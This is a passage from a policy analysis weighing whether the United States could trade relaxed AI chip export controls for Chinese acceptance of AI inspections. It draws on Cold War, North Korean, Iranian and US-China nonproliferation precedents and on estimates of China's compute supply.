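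SDI helped bring Gorbachev to Reykjavik with large concessions, so it gave Reagan leverage. He could not use that leverage to complete the deal because he valued SDI more than anything Gorbachev was offering. Moscow's insistence on a single package then held up the INF Treaty, which both sides wanted, until Gorbachev separated it from SDI in February 1987. Reagan had turned down large concessions to protect SDI, and the United States never deployed the system he had described. His defenders answer that nobody knew in 1986 that this would happen, and that he got the INF Treaty without giving up SDI.

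Washington gave up Safeguard when few people wanted it for its own sake, and gave up the INF missiles, which it had committed from the start to trade. The history of chip export controls is closer to that of SDI. BIS introduced the controls in 2022 for their direct effect on China's capabilities, without offering to trade them, and they have since gained supporters who value that effect.

### Paying North Korea and Iran for limits

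The agreements with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 look more like a trade of chips for inspections. In both, a government accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and limits on its nuclear programme in return for economic benefits.

| | North Korea: Agreed Framework, 1994 | Iran: nuclear deal, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors by a target date of 2003, and steps towards normal relations | Relief from American, European and UN sanctions over the nuclear programme |
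| Asked | A freeze on plutonium production at Yongbyon, followed by dismantlement | For ten years, no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium; for 15 years, no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium |
| Checked | IAEA monitoring of the freeze, with full inspections before key reactor parts arrived | Continuous IAEA monitoring of enrichment, and a procedure for visiting undeclared sites |

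North Korea stopped producing plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years and never finished two larger reactors, one there and one at Taechon. Linkage was probably a major cause, because the freeze began with the agreement and North Korea ended it within weeks of losing its fuel oil. Threats also helped. Before the talks succeeded, the United States had been seeking UN sanctions and considering an attack on Yongbyon.

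Both sides could complain about how the other carried out the agreement. Republicans who disliked it won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, and American oil shipments were often late. Washington did not ease most trade sanctions until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing them. Meanwhile, North Korea had been secretly seeking another route to a bomb through enriched uranium. American officials confronted it that October, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors could verify the freeze at Yongbyon without knowing about work elsewhere, and undeclared data centres would pose the same problem for an agreement on AI.

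Iran's deal covered its nuclear programme more completely. Iran removed about two-thirds of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The sanctions were lifted in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed the main steps.

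People still disagree about why Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. Supporters of pressure point to the sanctions that cut its oil exports sharply from 2012. Others reply that Iran had kept installing centrifuges under sanctions and agreed to limits only after Washington accepted that it could continue some enrichment. These explanations are compatible. The sanctions meant that Washington could offer valuable relief, and reducing its demand made the exchange acceptable to Tehran.

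In May 2018 President Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not restrain Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. That criticism resembles Nixon's view that cooperation on one issue should bring restraint on others. But Iran would have found a broader deal harder to accept, and the narrow one did limit its nuclear programme. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the United States left, then began to exceed them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent typically used in weapons.

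The deal had a snapback clause to protect the governments that lifted sanctions. If a participant reported serious Iranian non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted by themselves. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the UN sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as legally void, which left enforcement in doubt. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Iran had restricted inspectors' access.

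Iran had no equivalent protection when Washington broke the deal. It could only complain to the other participants or stop complying, and European governments could not persuade many of their companies to defy American sanctions. A snapback for chip licences would protect Washington in the same way, but it would not reassure Beijing that a future president would keep issuing them.

### Safety cooperation without a link

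Rivals sometimes cooperate on safety without concessions in return. During the Cold War the United States developed permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (Mallaby, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, says that Washington quietly cooperated with Moscow on them. Each government wanted the other to keep its weapons safe from thieves and rogue officers. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to notify each other of incidents that might cause a nuclear war. They signed that agreement eight months before SALT I, without waiting for a settlement on missiles.

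McGuire draws on this history to argue that Washington and Beijing could work together on some AI dangers while competing fiercely, and that Washington need not supply advanced chips to get such a deal. The argument is persuasive for incident notification or shared testing standards, which could benefit both governments even without chips in exchange, but less so for inspections. Washington could explain how a lock worked without learning where Moscow kept its warheads, whereas an inspector in a Chinese data centre would learn things that Beijing wants to hide. If Beijing expects to lose from inspections, a shared interest in safety may not persuade it to accept them.

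### What is different about chips

Grain helped feed Soviet livestock, and fuel oil ran North Korean power stations. Sanctions relief gave Iran more money, some of which it could spend on its armed forces. These benefits could support a weapons programme only indirectly, by freeing money and other resources. But an advanced chip could be used directly to train the kind of AI model the agency was meant to govern. McGuire's objection to selling China "key inputs" is therefore stronger than the usual complaint that trade enriches an adversary.

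Chips also keep working after the supplier stops selling them, so a Chinese laboratory could go on using its chips for years after Washington suspended export licences. It would eventually fall behind without newer ones, but that would be a slow punishment for expelling inspectors, especially if AI was advancing fast. Cutting off North Korea's oil took effect quickly because the country soon needed another shipment.

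The reactors promised to North Korea are a closer comparison because, like the chips, they were technology from the field under inspection. Reactors of that type produce plutonium, although it is harder to use in weapons than the plutonium from Yongbyon. To limit this danger, the negotiators agreed to withhold the key nuclear components until North Korea had satisfied the IAEA about its past activities. North Korea never did so and never received the components. Washington has also offered China sensitive technology in return for non-proliferation pledges, which provides some evidence of how Beijing responds to such an exchange.

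## How Washington traded technology for Chinese non-proliferation pledges

In the early 1980s Chinese companies sold uranium and heavy water to Argentina, South Africa and India without requiring inspections of how the buyers used them. China also rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and those that have them promise not to spread them. By 2001 China had joined the treaty and most similar agreements. In the meantime the United States had offered China reactors, satellites and powerful computers in return for promises about its exports. These offers are the closest precedent for trading chips for inspections.

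### A nuclear agreement that waited thirteen years

American law required a nuclear cooperation agreement before any company could sell China a reactor. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) reports that Beijing wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 and especially valued American technology, because most other countries had derived their reactors from it. Washington opened talks in 1981 and broke them off in 1982 over China's exports. When the talks resumed in 1983, American negotiators said in every round that an agreement depended on shared non-proliferation principles.

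China responded with its first commitments. It joined the IAEA in January 1984 and announced that it would require the agency's safeguards on its nuclear exports. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. American officials treated the toast as official policy, and in April Reagan watched negotiators initial the agreement in Beijing.

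Reports soon appeared that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. Washington delayed the agreement for another year while it asked for firmer assurances. Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, gave Chinese officials a written summary of what he understood they had promised. They refused to sign it, but by his account they agreed to it orally. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007) quotes Representative Edward Markey, who sarcastically called this a "triumph of diplomacy". Congress approved the agreement in December 1985, but barred exports under it until a president certified that China had explained its non-proliferation policies and that the United States could verify peaceful use.

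Reagan and George H. W. Bush never issued the certificate because of continuing doubts about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme. After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Congress passed a law suspending nuclear cooperation. China had made its promises but received no reactors, so Washington could still offer the same reward.

In 1996, news reports revealed that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 ring magnets, parts for enrichment centrifuges, to the laboratory at Kahuta. The Clinton administration briefly suspended Export-Import Bank financing for business in China. In May, Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, and Washington decided against sanctions. Chinese Foreign Ministry officials said privately that they had not known about the sale.

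The main exchange came with President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in October 1997. Beijing had asked for the 1985 agreement to take effect. In the weeks before the visit, it issued nuclear export regulations and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that agrees which nuclear goods require safeguards. It also promised Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in a confidential letter that it would not begin new nuclear projects in Iran. The NPT did not require this promise, because it allows civilian nuclear trade with members such as Iran. Clinton signed the certificate in January 1998, and American companies could apply for export licences from March.

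China seems to have kept its promise on Iran better than the one on Pakistan. It dropped a contract to build Iran a uranium conversion plant, although Iran later built one from Chinese designs. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China's remaining nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. But Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, cites an American government report of continued contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme in 1998. American intelligence still could not rule out such contacts in 2003.

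The United States was also slow to deliver. By April 2000 the Energy Department had held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology because Washington wanted a general assurance that China would not pass the technology on, while Beijing offered assurances only case by case. The two governments agreed on a procedure in 2003. Westinghouse signed a contract for four reactors in July 2007, 22 years after the original agreement.

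### Missile promises and satellite launches

Washington could offer a more immediate reward on missiles. In 1988 the Reagan administration began to license American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. American firms made most of the world's commercial satellites, so China could not build much of a launch business without those licences. The company that sold the launches, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, was also among those Washington accused of spreading missile technology.

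China's pledges concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. Its strictest limits apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China was not a member, but it offered three times to follow some of the rules in return for relief from American restrictions.

| What China promised | What Washington released | What happened next |
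|---|---|---|
| November 1991, confirmed in writing in February 1992: to observe the MTCR guidelines | Sanctions imposed in June 1991, which had blocked satellites and fast computers | New sanctions in August 1993, over missile parts sent to Pakistan |
| October 1994: not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently able to reach the MTCR limits | The 1993 sanctions | Further disputes over parts and technical help for Pakistan and Iran |
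| November 2000: not to help any country develop missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls | Sanctions for past transfers; Washington also agreed to process satellite licences again | New sanctions in September 2001, over technology sent to Pakistan |

Much of the early dispute was about the M-11, a missile whose advertised range of about 280 kilometres let Beijing say that it fell outside the MTCR limits. But that range assumed a warhead of about 800 kilograms, and the missile could fly further with a lighter one. The words "inherently able" closed this gap in 1994. Kan reports that by then China had delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, nine months after its written pledge. The 1993 sanctions covered only missile parts, because finding that China had sent whole missiles would have required much harsher penalties.

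Another gap concerned components. The MTCR consists of guidelines and an annex listing the goods they cover. In 1996 the State Department wrote that China had committed to both, but in 2000 a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress that China had accepted only the guidelines. These conflicting accounts would have made it hard for American officials to show that China had broken its promise. Medeiros blames both governments for the repeated disputes, saying that Chinese officials interpreted their pledges narrowly and American officials often exaggerated what the pledges contained.

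Beijing had reason to feel cheated by the November 2000 exchange. Washington had agreed to process satellite licences but not necessarily to approve them. Ten months later the Bush administration imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for sending missile technology to Pakistan. The Helms Amendment, an American law, extended the penalty to all Chinese government activity in fields such as space and electronics, so satellite exports to the whole country stopped, though no president had approved any since 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003) records no commercial satellite launches by China after 2000.

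China published the promised missile export controls in August 2002, as the two governments prepared for a presidential summit, even though the satellite trade had not resumed. It modelled its control list on the MTCR's. Washington welcomed the regulations but kept the sanctions because it doubted that Beijing would enforce them.

The satellites also posed a security risk to the United States. In 1998 the Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing on whether technical help from Loral, an American satellite maker, had improved the accuracy and reliability of Chinese missiles, including some aimed at the United States. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles, so engineers who investigate a failed launch will almost inevitably teach something useful for both.

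High-performance computers were the reward most like AI chips, and Washington gave much of it away. The 1992 waiver allowed exports of computers as well as satellites. In November 1993, while the second round of sanctions was still in force, the Clinton administration approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer for Chinese weather forecasting as a goodwill gesture. From 1996 it relaxed the limits on computer sales to many countries, including China, largely because ordinary machines were catching up with the old thresholds. Beijing did not have to promise anything in return. It did not agree until 1998 to let American officials check where the computers had gone, and each visit still needed its consent. High-performance computers were among the concerns of the Cox Committee, which conducted a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China, according to a Congressional Research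 Service summary of its report.

### How much of the change linkage explains

Medeiros interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 American officials to test whether China would have accepted many of these rules anyway as it opened to the world. He concluded that American policy played a significant and lasting part. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, reaches the same conclusion, according to the Rising Powers Initiative.

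American influence varied from one promise to another. Medeiros judges that without American pressure China would probably not have limited its missile exports or ended nuclear cooperation with Iran. American pressure only sped up changes already under way on IAEA membership and export regulations. It had little to do with China's accession to the NPT in March 1992, although that was the most important step and came just as Washington was lifting its missile sanctions.

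Beijing had other reasons to join the treaty. Support for it had become almost universal, and France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside it, had announced that it would join. Chinese officials were also coming to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China. Other scholars stress China's wish to escape its isolation after 1989. This is plausible, but Medeiros objects that much of that work used few or no Chinese sources.

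Timing is some of the best evidence for linkage. In 1992 China withdrew from a planned sale of a small research reactor to Iran just before Congress voted on whether to attach conditions to China's normal trading status. China officially gave technical reasons. American officials said at the time that it would have felt free to go ahead if Congress had imposed the conditions. In September 1995 China also suspended the sale of two larger reactors to Iran after repeated American requests, though it cited financial and technical difficulties.

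China's own security interests help explain why the same pressure achieved less over Pakistan. A nuclear-armed Pakistan kept India occupied and reduced the risk that China would have to fight to protect its ally. Beijing could more easily do without the money and goodwill it gained from selling reactors to Iran. In terms of the earlier example, the American offer was enough to make up for what China would lose in Iran but not in Pakistan.

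The growth of China's arms control bureaucracy is harder to separate from American influence. In 1982 the Foreign Ministry had only a small new division for disarmament, and for much of the decade the nuclear industry's ministry decided on nuclear exports. American demands forced Chinese agencies to find people who understood arms control, and meetings with American specialists helped train them. These officials could then argue for controls inside the government and write the regulations. China kept its nuclear promises better than its missile promises, probably partly because nuclear companies were few and centrally run, while the aerospace industry was large, wanted export income and was hard to supervise.

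Medeiros acknowledges that the people he interviewed may have given self-serving accounts, and that no one can measure how large each incentive was because the negotiating records are classified. His evidence can show that American offers and threats often came before changes in Chinese policy. It is weaker on how much Washington gave up for each change, which a negotiator offering chips would most want to know.

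Linkage also led Chinese officials to see many of the promises as political favours that depended on good relations with Washington, rather than as rules worth keeping for their own sake. In 1998 Beijing reportedly offered to stop selling missiles to Iran if the United States denied missile defences to Taiwan, but the two sides did not agree. By 2001 American missile defence had become, according to Medeiros (2001), a central security dispute between the two countries, and Beijing was losing interest in further arms control. If China accepted an AI agency only in exchange for chips, it might likewise threaten to expel the agency's inspectors over an arms sale to Taiwan.

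### Applying the precedent to chips

Several of the disputes were about contracts China had signed before making a promise. In 1991 American officials discovered that China was building a reactor in Algeria without IAEA safeguards. Beijing replied that it had signed the agreement in February 1983, before it joined the IAEA. It had given Kennedy a copy of the contract in 1988, but his office had failed to pass it on. Algeria accepted inspections after American pressure. China made the same argument about missile contracts signed before November 2000, and about a second power reactor for Pakistan in 2004, when it was about to join a stricter group of nuclear suppliers. An agreement on AI would therefore need to specify whether it covered data centres already under construction and chips China already owned.

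The nuclear agreement also shows that a reward can keep its bargaining value while it is withheld. Washington could use the same reactors to seek new promises in 1985 and 1997 because it had not delivered them. Satellites worked similarly because every launch needed another licence. Many of the satellites also belonged to foreign customers and left Chinese custody once they were in orbit, whereas exported chips would stay in China.

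China's non-proliferation promises were easier to check than limits on AI would be, because Washington usually learned of violations by watching the buyers. American satellites could see a reactor in the Algerian desert, and missile shipments to Pakistan left traces there. If China broke a limit on training AI models, all the evidence might stay inside a Chinese data centre.

The largest difference is that none of the promises Washington rewarded with technology restricted China's own nuclear weapons or missiles, though China lost some export income and some influence over its customers. Beijing resisted inspections even of imported equipment, and during the talks on the 1985 agreement it "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on American supplies, according to a memorandum that Kan and Holt quote. It eventually accepted annual visits by American officials to reactors covered by the agreement,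 under terms drafted in 1987 and signed in 1998. If an agency inspected only data centres with licensed American chips, its inspections would resemble those visits.

To confirm that China had declared all its large data centres, inspectors would also need access to sites full of Chinese chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, allows members to request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. China has accepted inspections of its own facilities under the convention, but Medeiros finds no American influence on that decision. China had supported a ban on chemical weapons since the 1970s, partly because Japan had used them against Chinese troops in the 1930s and 1940s.

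## What the controls are worth to China

Beijing wanted the reactors and satellite launches that Washington used as rewards in the 1980s and 1990s, but it has been much less eager to accept American AI chips. During 2026, Chinese officials kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, even though Chinese companies were trying hard to buy them. The value of relaxed controls to Beijing depends on how short of compute China is and what it can get without a deal.

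### How far behind China is

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Mallaby that even on the most generous assumptions about production, Huawei's output in 2026 would probably amount to 4 per cent of Nvidia's in AI compute, a measure that combines the number of chips with their power. This figure is a poor guide to how much compute each country's developers can use, because it covers one year's output from two companies. It leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, rent or smuggle, and the chips that Google and AMD design in the United States.

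Figures for 2025 are roughly consistent with McGuire's. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* cites an internal American government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, and other projections of 700,000 or more. By the middle of the year, Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million chips of its Blackwell generation, then its newest. Huawei's projected output for the whole year was between 6 and 19 per cent of that number, and would be a smaller share of Nvidia's full-year total. McGuire estimates that Nvidia's best chip is about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, which would reduce Huawei's total computing power to between 1 and 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

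The projections for Huawei differ so much partly because it had been illicitly getting processors from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir. The chips Huawei assembled from this stock added to China's compute, but they don't show what Chinese factories can make.

The gap between the two countries' models is much narrower. In Mallaby's informed judgement, the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, though McGuire was unsure of the exact distance. One reason for the difference is that a laboratory can train a fairly good model on a small number of chips, but needs far more to run many experiments and serve millions of users. According to McGuire, Chinese officials and the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba say that a lack of compute is holding them back.

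### What Washington could offer

"Relaxing the controls" could mean selling finished chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment, or allowing remote access. The table ranks these four options from 1 (most) to 4 (least). The rankings are judgements, explained below.

| Concession | Usefulness in the first year | Help towards independence | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 1 | 3 | 2 |
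| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Remote access | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Chinese companies could use finished chips almost immediately. The H200 is especially useful for training, and most developers already know Nvidia's software, which is easier to use than Huawei's. McGuire thought that the H200s under discussion could add about as much compute as China makes in a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) estimates that the recent change in American policy reduces the per-chip performance gap between restricted Nvidia chips and those China may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

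American officials have argued that chip sales to China keep the country dependent on American suppliers by taking customers from Huawei. Rhodium Group doubts this would last, because Chinese companies would still support Huawei in case Washington cut them off again. If Washington also allowed better chips whenever Huawei caught up, Beijing would have another reason to help Huawei improve.

High-bandwidth memory would help Huawei complete more of its own processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Memory therefore increasingly limits what a fast processor can do. But China stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before Washington closed the gaps in its controls, so new supplies would be worth little until that stock ran low. China could also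 stockpile again under an agreement, which would weaken any later threat to stop sales.

Equipment would add almost nothing in the first year, because a factory needs time to install machines and learn to use them. In the longer run it would be worth more than anything else on the list. AI processors are much larger than phone chips, so Chinese factories, working with older machines, lose more of them to defects. Better equipment would let China make more and better processors, until it no longer needed Nvidia. Washington could not take back the machines, but they need foreign parts and engineers. Rhodium Group reports that ASML and the Japanese supplier Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines relied on by SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips. Washington and its allies could offer servicing without new equipment and stop it fairly quickly.

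Remote access to chips would be the easiest concession to withdraw. McGuire told Mallaby that stopping chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect, but an American cloud company could cut off a customer immediately. Mallaby objected that the company would first have to know which accounts were Chinese, and McGuire conceded that this was complicated. Chinese developers would also keep any models they had trained on rented chips after losing access.

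The concessions that Washington could most easily withdraw would leave China most dependent on the United States. Beijing would probably offer the most in return for chipmaking equipment, which Washington has the most reason to refuse. It would probably offer the least for remote access to chips, which would be the safest concession for Washington to make.

### The licensed chips that Beijing kept out

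Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s. The limit for each company is 75,000 chips according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), and 100,000 according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The combined limit is therefore about 750,000 to one million chips.

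Very few of these chips reached mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by early November several large internet companies had about that many, and another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to send more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October.

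Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. If they sold for $25,000 to $40,000 each, there would be between 60,000 and 96,000. Deliveries to the mainland by December 2026 were therefore probably in the tens of thousands. At the same prices, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold, or the figure of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, is too high.

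Chinese companies clearly wanted more American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that American rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders. Buyers who expect to receive a small part of an order have a reason to order more than they need, so these numbers probably exaggerate demand. Prices are better evidence. In late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

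Beijing's main concern was dependence on the United States. According to AsiaOne, officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running trained models). China had taken a similar step in 2024, when its main planning agency issued energy-efficiency rules that technically barred data centres from installing the H20.

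A limit of 200,000 H200s is the closest thing to a public estimate of how many Beijing wants on present terms, and is well below what Washington has licensed. Beijing seems to want imported chips where Chinese ones are weakest, while leaving Huawei enough customers to keep improving. The Chinese government would therefore concede very little in return for simply raising the number of licences, although Chinese companies would welcome the change.

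Beijing might value the same chips more highly than it does under the present rule if their supply were assured for several years. Part of its reluctance comes from the risk that Washington will change its mind, as it did over the H20 in 2025. But even with an assured supply, it would still want to build a Chinese chip industry. Beijing may also be exaggerating its indifference to get a better offer, and its import decisions would look much the same either way.

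### A simulation of the chip dispute

These purchases also can't show whether Beijing would accept inspections in return for something better. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play governments, companies and other parties affected by AI policy. One of its simulations covered the October 2022 export controls and had 13 actors, built from dated public records of what the real ones had done. The models could propose joint action to each other and formed 77 coalitions, none of which included actors from both the American and Chinese sides.

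That result does not necessarily rule out an exchange, because it depended on the instructions. When Le and colleagues told the models to look for partners across the divide, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed it. They attribute the difference to the instruction and treat the divide as a default assumption rather than a barrier. In another of their exercises, covering 15 laws and policies, the models approached China more often than any other actor.

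The simulation deserves little weight for other reasons too. Public records capture speeches, lobbying and lawsuits much better than private negotiations, where governments would probably first explore a trade of this kind. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the real aftermath of the 2022 controls, in which case the models would be repeating the hostility rather than predicting it. And because the simulation concerned Washington imposing controls, it did not test how the Chinese actor would respond to an offer to relax them.

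### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

The more compute China can get without a deal, the less it would give up for one. In the worked example, relaxed controls are worth 5 to Beijing and the agency is worth minus 3. If Beijing already had 40 per cent of the benefit by other means, relaxed controls would add only 3, and it would gain nothing from the exchange.

China gets some of its computing power from smuggled chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). House investigators had questioned him for more than 11 hours two days earlier. His defence was that Nvidia did not know (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

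Smuggled chips are an expensive substitute. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which the controls still cover. That is over three times the price of an H200 server. At such prices a company might buy enough chips for research, but it would struggle to fill a very large data centre. It would also depend on sellers who could disappear after an arrest.

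Renting chips through the cloud was a larger gap in the controls. McGuire told Mallaby earlier in 2026 that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. The November 2026 rule on remote access has narrowed that gap for data centres abroad. If BIS can enforce the rule, permission to rent will become more valuable to Chinese companies, and Washington will have more to offer. But a company could try to stay below the rule's limit by splitting a large job among several front companies.

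Distillation is cheaper still. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. As Mallaby explained, an American laboratory might pay physicists with doctorates to write and solve difficult problems. A Chinese laboratory can get much of the same training material by questioning the finished American model, without importing or renting any chips.

Distillation helps explain how Chinese models stay within months of American ones despite the hardware shortage. McGuire expects it to become more useful as American models improve, which would offset part of the American lead. But distillation replaces only some of the work of training and none of the compute needed for inference, so a Chinese company that had copied an excellent model would still need chips to serve its customers.

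These routes reduce what Beijing would give in return for licensed chips, by different amounts. Distillation mainly reduces the compute needed for training, the use for which Beijing still allows H200 imports. None of the three gives China what chipmaking equipment would, so they reduce the value of that concession much less.

### Whether time is on Washington's side

China's dependence on American chips could fall as its own factories expand, or rise as frontier models need more compute. A fall is plausible because Chinese laboratories have already begun to manage without Nvidia. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on domestic chips and wrote code about as well as American models. The article also argued that AI progress had plateaued, which the advances of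 the following months disproved. GLM-5 is still good evidence that Chinese chips can train a strong model, but one model doesn't show that China has enough of those chips.

McGuire argued the opposite in his interview with Mallaby. Each new generation of frontier models needs more compute, so a shortage that was tolerable in 2025 becomes more damaging every year. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute inside the country to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless the United States supplied a lot of it.

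Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's demand for compute doubles every six to ten months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 to 4 each year. Chinese developers will fall further short of what frontier training requires if the compute available to them grows more slowly than that, and will catch up if it grows faster.

Huawei's plans suggest that catching up will be hard. Based on the company's own schedule, McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times in two years. Even if Nvidia made no more chips than it does now, Huawei would then have to make 3.4 times as many as it does now to keep its present share of compute.

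That forecast may be too pessimistic about Huawei. At the average rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit calculations, Nvidia's performance would grow about 2.6-fold in two years. For the gap to reach 17-fold, Nvidia would have to improve faster than usual or Huawei would have to replace its best chip with a weaker one.

Even the starting point, Huawei's production in 2025, is uncertain. Projections range from 200,000 chips to 700,000 or more, a factor of at least 3.5, which is about how much frontier demand grows in a year on the faster estimate. An analyst therefore could not tell from these projections whether Huawei was keeping up or falling a year further behind.

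Both sides may be right about different uses of chips. Chinese processors could soon be good enough for most inference but keep falling further behind what frontier training requires. Beijing reserves its limited import approvals for training, which fits this pattern. Washington's leverage would then grow over a few frontier laboratories and shrink over the rest of the Chinese economy.

A particular offer can also lose value while China's shortage grows. If an agreement permitted only H200-class chips, they would soon fall far behind Nvidia's newest products. At one doubling every 1.43 years, the gap would grow from 3.54 times to more than 7 times in less than a year and a half. Beijing would probably ask for a ceiling that rose over time.

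The most useful figure for settling the dispute would be how much compute Chinese factories add each year, excluding processors from TSMC and memory from old stockpiles. If that amount more than quadrupled each year, it would strongly suggest that American leverage was shrinking. If it less than doubled, it would strongly suggest that American leverage was growing. Analysts would also need to know how long the stock of foreign memory will last, because Huawei's output could fall suddenly when it runs out.

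Regular tests of the best American and Chinese models would provide a separate check. If the gap between them grew from six months towards the 18 to 24 months that McGuire considers decisive, the controls would be having a greater effect. If it stayed at three to six months, analysts would have to find out how much of China's progress came from distillation, which Washington might be able to restrict, and how much came from Chinese hardware, which it could not.

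Prices on the unofficial market would respond sooner than either measure. The price of H200 servers had risen threefold by October 2026, but Beijing caused part of that rise by keeping licensed chips in Hong Kong, so not all of it can be read as a sign of growing leverage.

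## What China could be asked to accept and what it wants

In July 2026 China founded an international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), without asking for chips in return. China will therefore take part in some kinds of AI governance without concessions on chips. But WAICO has no inspectors, and the United States would have little reason to loosen its export controls in exchange for China joining an agency without inspectors.

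### China's own organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement there a year later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members soon after the ceremony: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran had joined, but the United States and the countries of the European Union had not. By November there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in Cao and Sun's *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

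Magliveras (2026), a legal scholar who reviewed the agreement article by article, lists WAICO's functions as matching countries that need AI with suppliers, helping members build their skills, aligning their rules and technical standards, encouraging joint research and open-source software, and working with the UN and other organisations. None of these involves inspecting members. The agreement also confines WAICO to civilian AI, so even if it had inspectors, they could not rule out a large training run in a military data centre.

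WAICO's Council could set up new subsidiary bodies, and Magliveras thinks the organisation might produce binding principles without a new treaty. But the United States would have no veto if it joined. The Council first seeks consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 39 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could carry a decision. The United States and China are both unlikely to let 18 other governments decide who enters their data centres.

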